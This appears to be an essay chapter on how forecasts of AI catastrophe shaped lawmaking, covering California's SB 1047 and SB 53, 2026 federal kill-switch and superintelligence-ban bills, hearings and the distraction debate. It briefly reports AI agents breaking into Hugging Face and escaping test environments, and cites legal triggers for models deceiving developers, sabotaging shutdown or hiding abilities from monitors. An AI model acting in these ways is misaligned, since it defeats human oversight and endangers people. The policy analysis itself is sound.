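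## What the forecasts do to lawmaking

Few voters rank AI among their main concerns, but lawmakers have responded quickly to forecasts of catastrophe. In September 2026 a senator tried to pass an AI kill-switch law without a committee hearing, and in October New York's city council questioned four AI companies under oath. Critics say talk of extinction makes legislatures decide badly, while defenders say it made them face a danger they had ignored. People can test these claims without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, because a legislature can follow a good process and still turn out to be wrong.

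### Four tests of a debate

Range is the number of different options lawmakers consider, including doing nothing and dealing with a more immediate problem instead. If the only choices are a ban and no rules at all, the debate has little range, however long it lasts.

Breadth means the range of fields from which lawmakers hear evidence. The argument that AI will kill everyone has several steps, from building a superintelligence to wiping out every human settlement, and nobody is an expert on all of them. A hearing with only engineers lacks breadth even if they disagree with each other.

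Separation means judging how likely a disaster is separately from what to do about it. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent can think a particular bill useless, while someone who puts it at 1 per cent thinks the same bill worth passing. Lawmakers confuse the two questions when they treat a frightening estimate as proof that their bill is good, or a bad bill as proof that the danger is imaginary.

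Revision means that proposals change when somebody finds a fault in them, and that people say what evidence would change their minds.

Passing these tests takes time. A legislature that expects a disaster within weeks may be right to skip some of them, but one that expects it within ten years has time for hearings.

### California's two attempts

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms" that fall far short of extinction, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

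The debate included a wide range of views. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta. In August 2024 Wiener responded to criticism by dropping a proposed state agency and the attorney general's power to sue a developer for negligence before any harm had occurred. Both houses passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

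*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) recounts Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047, Wiener's AI safety bill. Newsom said the bill could burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation. He also said it focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive. Both objections concern the remedy rather than the likelihood of a catastrophe. Wiener could hardly have satisfied both, because a law that also covered small models would burden more companies.

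Newsom then asked Li and two other academics to lead a group that would advise on rules for the most powerful models. Its June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener wrote similar measures into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must now publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The draft bill that Anthropic promotes in Congress uses the same figures.

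California did well on revision, since the failure of SB 1047 led to expert advice and then to a law, SB 53. But the compromise dropped compulsory outside audits and the shutdown requirement. Developers must report four kinds of incident to the state. Three involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it met that last description. SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, which Soares already thought too mild for a danger of extinction.

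### The federal bills of 2026

In March 2026, months before the September wave, Senator Bernie Sanders used worst-case forecasts as grounds for a bill to halt the construction of data centres until Congress passed safeguards on AI. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) lists the warnings of "catastrophic consequences" behind the bill. They include Musk's remark about "summoning the demon", his prediction that robots will replace all jobs, and Amodei's that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar workers. Halting construction might slow AI down, but a senator reading the list couldn't tell whether Sanders mainly wanted to prevent extinction or unemployment.

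The Hugging Face break-in gave lawmakers an event to respond to. On 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed it, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Its main provision would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

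According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the act would apply to a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million, and the company offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The government could step in if the system's unintended behaviour caused ten deaths or $100 million of damage, or earlier if, for instance, the system sabotaged a shutdown order or hid its abilities from its monitors. Officials would have to keep their orders proportionate, and might begin by limiting access. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) puts the fine for defying an emergency order at up to $20 million a day.

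Under these conditions, the bill might not have covered every model involved in the incident that prompted it. Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power* reports that at least one of the models in the break-in was unreleased, and a model without outside users earns no revenue from them.

Five days after the bill appeared, the 1,100 AI company employees published their letter, "Pacing the Frontier". People with very different estimates of the danger could sign it, because someone can support building tools to pace AI development without deciding whether anyone should use them.

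Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, is dated 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have prompted the bill. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders's office justified it with the recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

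On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips committees and votes unless a senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

| Measure | Who it covers | Main requirement | Outcome |
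|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Safety plan, outside audits, ability to shut down | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports | Became law |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Costly models earning at least $500 million a year | Ability to shut down, and obedience to federal orders | Introduced |
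| AI Emergency Button Act, September 2026 | Advanced models sold in the US | Kill switch that the company controls | Blocked by one senator |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Everyone | Permanent ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI | Introduced |

The proposals ranged widely. Trump's executive order in June had already offered the mildest option, a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the ban as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on more modest measures, and reports that possible presidential candidates were rushing to release their own plans. But lawmakers can propose many options without comparing them. The shutdown requirement from the failed SB 1047 returned two years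 later in two federal bills, one that let companies control the shutdown and one that let the government order it. A committee could have compared those designs, but Kennedy's procedure did not allow for that.

### Who gave evidence

*Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators of both parties were to hear from Hinton, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. All three know the subject well and consider the danger grave. The senators might have learned a good deal about that danger, but not why most AI researchers worry more about other problems than about extinction. Two weeks later, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50 per cent chance that AI companies would automate their research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). This kind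 of forecast is better for lawmakers than a p(doom) because they will be able to check it.

New York's city council heard from more people. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that dozens of speakers were scheduled across 14 panels. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build’* (2026) adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google came only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away even after a subpoena to its parent company. Coxon told the council it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. This was a stronger claim than he made in September, when he described other people's beliefs, and the reports mention no new evidence for it.

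Prospect finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off the whole scramble. The linguist Emily Bender's complaint about the coverage also applies to hearings, where people from the industry, alarmed or not, fill most of the prominent seats. Hinton, for example, suspects that present AI systems may be conscious, but according to Prospect very few cognitive scientists agree. His expertise in building neural networks doesn't settle that question, and it is even less relevant to whether a virus could reach every human settlement.

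But only people who have worked at the laboratories can describe what their systems do before release, how managers respond to warnings and how much computing power goes to safety. A committee would do well to ask them about what they have seen, and microbiologists, security engineers and lawyers about the rest of the argument.

### Probabilities, remedies and haste

At the New York hearing the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies to quantify the worst case. Dugan quotes Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, as answering that she didn't know and didn't think it mattered whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, since none of these was remotely acceptable. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, also reports that none of the companies could say how big the risk was. Menin called their answers "troubling at best".

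Whether the number matters depends on how burdensome the precaution is. A kill switch that imposes little burden could be worthwhile at 1 per cent as well as at 20, so for that choice Dwyer would be right. A permanent ban would be far more burdensome, and might be worthwhile at 20 per cent but not at 1. If OpenAI finds even a 1 per cent chance unacceptable, as Dwyer's answer implies, it has to explain why it keeps building.

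People who disagree about the odds of an AI catastrophe can still support the same law. The Los Angeles Times quotes two AI company employees who endorsed the Ban Act. One, an OpenAI safety researcher, thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. The other, a Google DeepMind engineer, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

Schiff (2026), in *The Race to Stop an AI From Destroying Mankind*, introduced a video by saying that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned that AI could destroy humanity within a decade, and that Congress therefore had to move urgently. The two executives, Altman and Amodei, had called for slower development that week, but the ten-year figure that caused the alarm was Hubinger's. Attributing it to them makes it sound like the industry's official estimate.

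In its haste, the Senate also missed a chance to improve Kennedy's bill. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. The House version addressed this problem well, because its cost and revenue thresholds would exclude most such products. Paul then offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, and Kennedy refused because another study might mean more delay. A month later, Frazier (2026) still objected in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the kill-switch proposals left it dangerously unclear who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

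*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, at first defined superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might have argued that products already on sale met that definition. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* shows that three weeks later the sponsors had revised the definition, so that a system had to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI able to overthrow the government. The ban is permanent, so if scientists learned how to make superintelligence safe, Congress would have to pass another law to allow it.

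In November Amodei proposed a middle course of mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this "regulatory capture". The charge raises a fair question about motive, but it doesn't identify a fault in the plan. To support it, Sacks would have to show that the rules would hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. Compulsory assessments might do that if they applied to small companies. The waiting period seems less likely to, because it would bind whichever company had the strongest models, and in November that was arguably Anthropic.

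### Whether extinction crowds out other laws

The experiments on headlines found no consistent sign that warnings of extinction distract readers from other harms of AI, but they couldn't test whether the warnings distract legislatures. A reader can worry about both, but a committee can't spend the same morning on superintelligence and biased hiring software.

Müller and Spielkamp make the critics' case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, on behalf of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. If even a 1 per cent chance of extinction is multiplied by all the people who might ever live, they argue, it will outweigh any present harm, so policymakers can't give the two concerns equal weight. They also point to money, such as the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed to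 AI safety research, and to staff. In 2022 a fellowship that it funded placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of the four senators leading the Senate's "Insight Forums" on AI.

Their argument about arithmetic works against people who reason that way, but few lawmakers do. Sanders wants to protect people from both superintelligence and unemployment. The placement shows that Open Philanthropy had access to a senator, not that the access displaced anything. One of the Senate's nine forums concerned doomsday scenarios and similar risks. The others covered subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

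Swoboda and colleagues divide the distraction hypothesis into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI instead of present AI. The second is that these effects would distract from real harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

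They accept that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to 25.2 billion dollars, but think the launch of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about AI. They find that executives are prominent among those raising the alarm but not alone, and say that executives in tobacco and energy dominated policy debates while playing risks down. They cite Newsom as evidence that fear of catastrophe does not distract lawmakers from present problems, since he vetoed the bill on catastrophe but signed several on deepfakes and other current harms. They concede that some distraction is possible, because a choice such as how much to spend on cleaning biased data may depend on which danger a government fears most.

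The analysis shows that critics have assumed a causal link they haven't demonstrated. It is weaker evidence that distraction doesn't happen, because an effect can exist without having been demonstrated. Legislators had also spent seven months on the bill before Newsom vetoed it. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, though this doesn't make their reasoning wrong.

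They take their data largely from Erich Grunewald, who in 2023 looked at what had happened since that spring, when the pause letter and the statement on extinction appeared. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Google searches for most critics of present harms held steady or rose. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. Grunewald also estimated how interest in existential risk affected searches for related subjects. Most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero, though interest in copyright seemed to fall.

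One of Grunewald's findings favours the critics. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects closely related to extinction. He thinks this is natural for an international meeting, because countries can handle bias in their own laws. He calls each piece of his evidence weak, and he works in AI governance, closer to those who worry about extinction. Interest in every aspect of AI was also growing in 2023, so present harms might have gained more attention without the extinction warnings.

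Counts of AI laws are consistent with his data. Newsom's office said he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047, on matters such as deepfakes, watermarks on AI images, and the protection of children and workers. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted by 38 states in 2025, few of which concerned catastrophe. In May 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The debate on extinction did produce SB 53.

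Many other bills on present harms haven't passed, but neither have most bills on catastrophe. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists proposals in Congress against AI scams and for labelling AI-made content in federal publications. Slow progress on both subjects suggests that Congress finds it hard to pass any AI law, and that forecasts of extinction are not the main obstacle. Counting bills can't show which laws legislators would have passed without the forecasts. Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing the hours that committees spend on each subject before and after a wave of warnings.

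Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) suggest in *The Stories We Govern By* that three groups in the AI debate narrow the policies that seem possible by treating the future as largely settled. In their account, people who warn of extinction push for centralised control, those who want to speed AI up reject regulation, and some scholars of present harms come close to calling reform futile. They studied one manifesto from each group, so their evidence covers how advocates write, not what lawmakers do. In 2026, at least, lawmakers proposed many measures between centralised control and no regulation.

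The camps also want many of the same laws. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) find in *Views on AI aren't binary* that both camps believe companies don't take responsibility seriously enough, and that both support impact assessments and stronger regulation. The New York council's proposed whistleblower protection would help an employee who reports a biased lending model as much as one who reports a rogue agent. In such cases, a warning about catastrophe can help pass a law that people worried about present harms already wanted.

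### Warnings and the race with China

The warnings have helped put some neglected dangers on the agenda. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in early September to speed up AI oversight bills. Like Sanders, they cited agents that had escaped their test environments. The forecasts had described this danger in advance, and the incidents persuaded lawmakers that it was real.

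Warnings can also make governments want to build AI faster. The 2023 *Nature* editorial, as Swoboda and colleagues report, argued that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations, since a technology powerful enough to end the world seems too powerful to leave to a rival. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) add that executives warn of catastrophe while demanding money, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so they can stay ahead of China.

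An example with invented numbers shows when a warning has this effect. A country expects its rival to race. If only the rival races, there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs each country 100, and if both race the chance is 15 per cent. Falling behind costs 10, but only if the world survives. Racing then has an expected cost of

0.15 × 100 = 15

and holding back has an expected cost of

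0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 10 = 19

So the country races even though it believes the warning. If the risk were 45 per cent when it raced and 30 per cent when it held back, its expected loss would be 45 from racing and 37 from holding back, and it would hold back. A moderate warning can therefore fail to stop a race that a much graver one would stop. If both countries held back and the risk fell to 2 per cent, each would have an expected loss of 2, so an agreement to hold back is better than racing under either warning.

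This is why Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, tried to change how the New York council saw the race. When Menin asked how to balance safety with competition, Ya Libnan quotes him as saying that "misaligned AI is everyone's adversary" and might one day be more powerful than China. Winning the race is worth nothing if nobody can control the system, but this argument persuades only people who already accept a high risk of losing control. The Ban Act would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, while Dugan reports that the administration had dismissed calls for global governance of AI.

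### Calling it a panic

Some critics think rules should be rejected if they were produced by fear. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, published by the Abundance Institute, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) use "technopanic" for an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They grant that algorithms can do real harm and that many critics argue calmly, but they argue that extreme rhetoric crowds out reasoned deliberation and pushes politicians towards rules aimed at whichever harm seems most prominent. State legislators had introduced over 90 AI bills by the middle of 2023 and nearly 600 by April 2024. In May 2023 Kennedy, who later proposed the Emergency Button Act, suggested that a Senate hearing start from the assumption that AI wants to kill us.

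Some writers warn that laws made at times of peak fear include some of the worst in American history, such as the internment of Japanese people during the Second World War and the domestic spying that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. These examples show that fear can lead to terrible laws, but not how often it does. Public disgust at the meat-packing industry led to the food safety laws of 1906, which few people now regret. A fair test would count all the laws passed in alarm, including the ones that worked.

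The comparison with nuclear weapons partly weakens Weiss-Blatt and colleagues' argument. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that human life would end before the century did unless a single world government controlled the major weapons. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues are glad that nobody listened, and say that countries have managed the danger through voluntary and mostly peaceful means. But countries have also relied on binding treaties and international inspectors. The history of nuclear weapons is good evidence against drastic remedies such as world government, and also evidence for moderate rules that governments can enforce.

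Weiss-Blatt and colleagues' strongest objection concerns trade-offs. Bostrom has suggested that preventing catastrophe might require surveillance of everyone on Earth, and other proposals would track advanced chips worldwide or allow only governments to build the most powerful systems. The critics say that people who propose these measures ignore the danger of giving a state such power and don't explain how they would persuade China to join. These drawbacks still matter even if there is a small risk of extinction, but a lawmaker who has heard only the forecast may never learn about them.

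But they also concede that most governments had not yet acted on such calls. One of the firmest measures they mention, Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT in 2023, was a response to privacy concerns, and it was more drastic than anything a government had done in response to forecasts of human extinction.

Luccioni and LaCroix also describe a moral panic about AI, but they think the companies cultivate it and that it paralyses efforts to deal with the harm their products do now. They want governments to enforce accountability and adapt existing rules. A lawmaker who accepts that there is a panic still can't infer from that how to vote, since one group uses the idea to argue for fewer new rules and the other to argue for holding companies to account.

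According to Bristow and colleagues, researchers who worry about catastrophe complain that opponents dismiss them with words such as "fearmongering" instead of answering them. Trump's remark that the danger is a hoax is an example. Adam Thierer, who co-wrote the technopanic paper, gave a better response when Reason asked him about the Kill Switch Act in July. He argued that the government was very unlikely to use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and that companies might meet the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. The act's sponsors could address these objections by changing the bill, for instance by requiring regular shutdown drills, but no amendment would answer a charge of panic.
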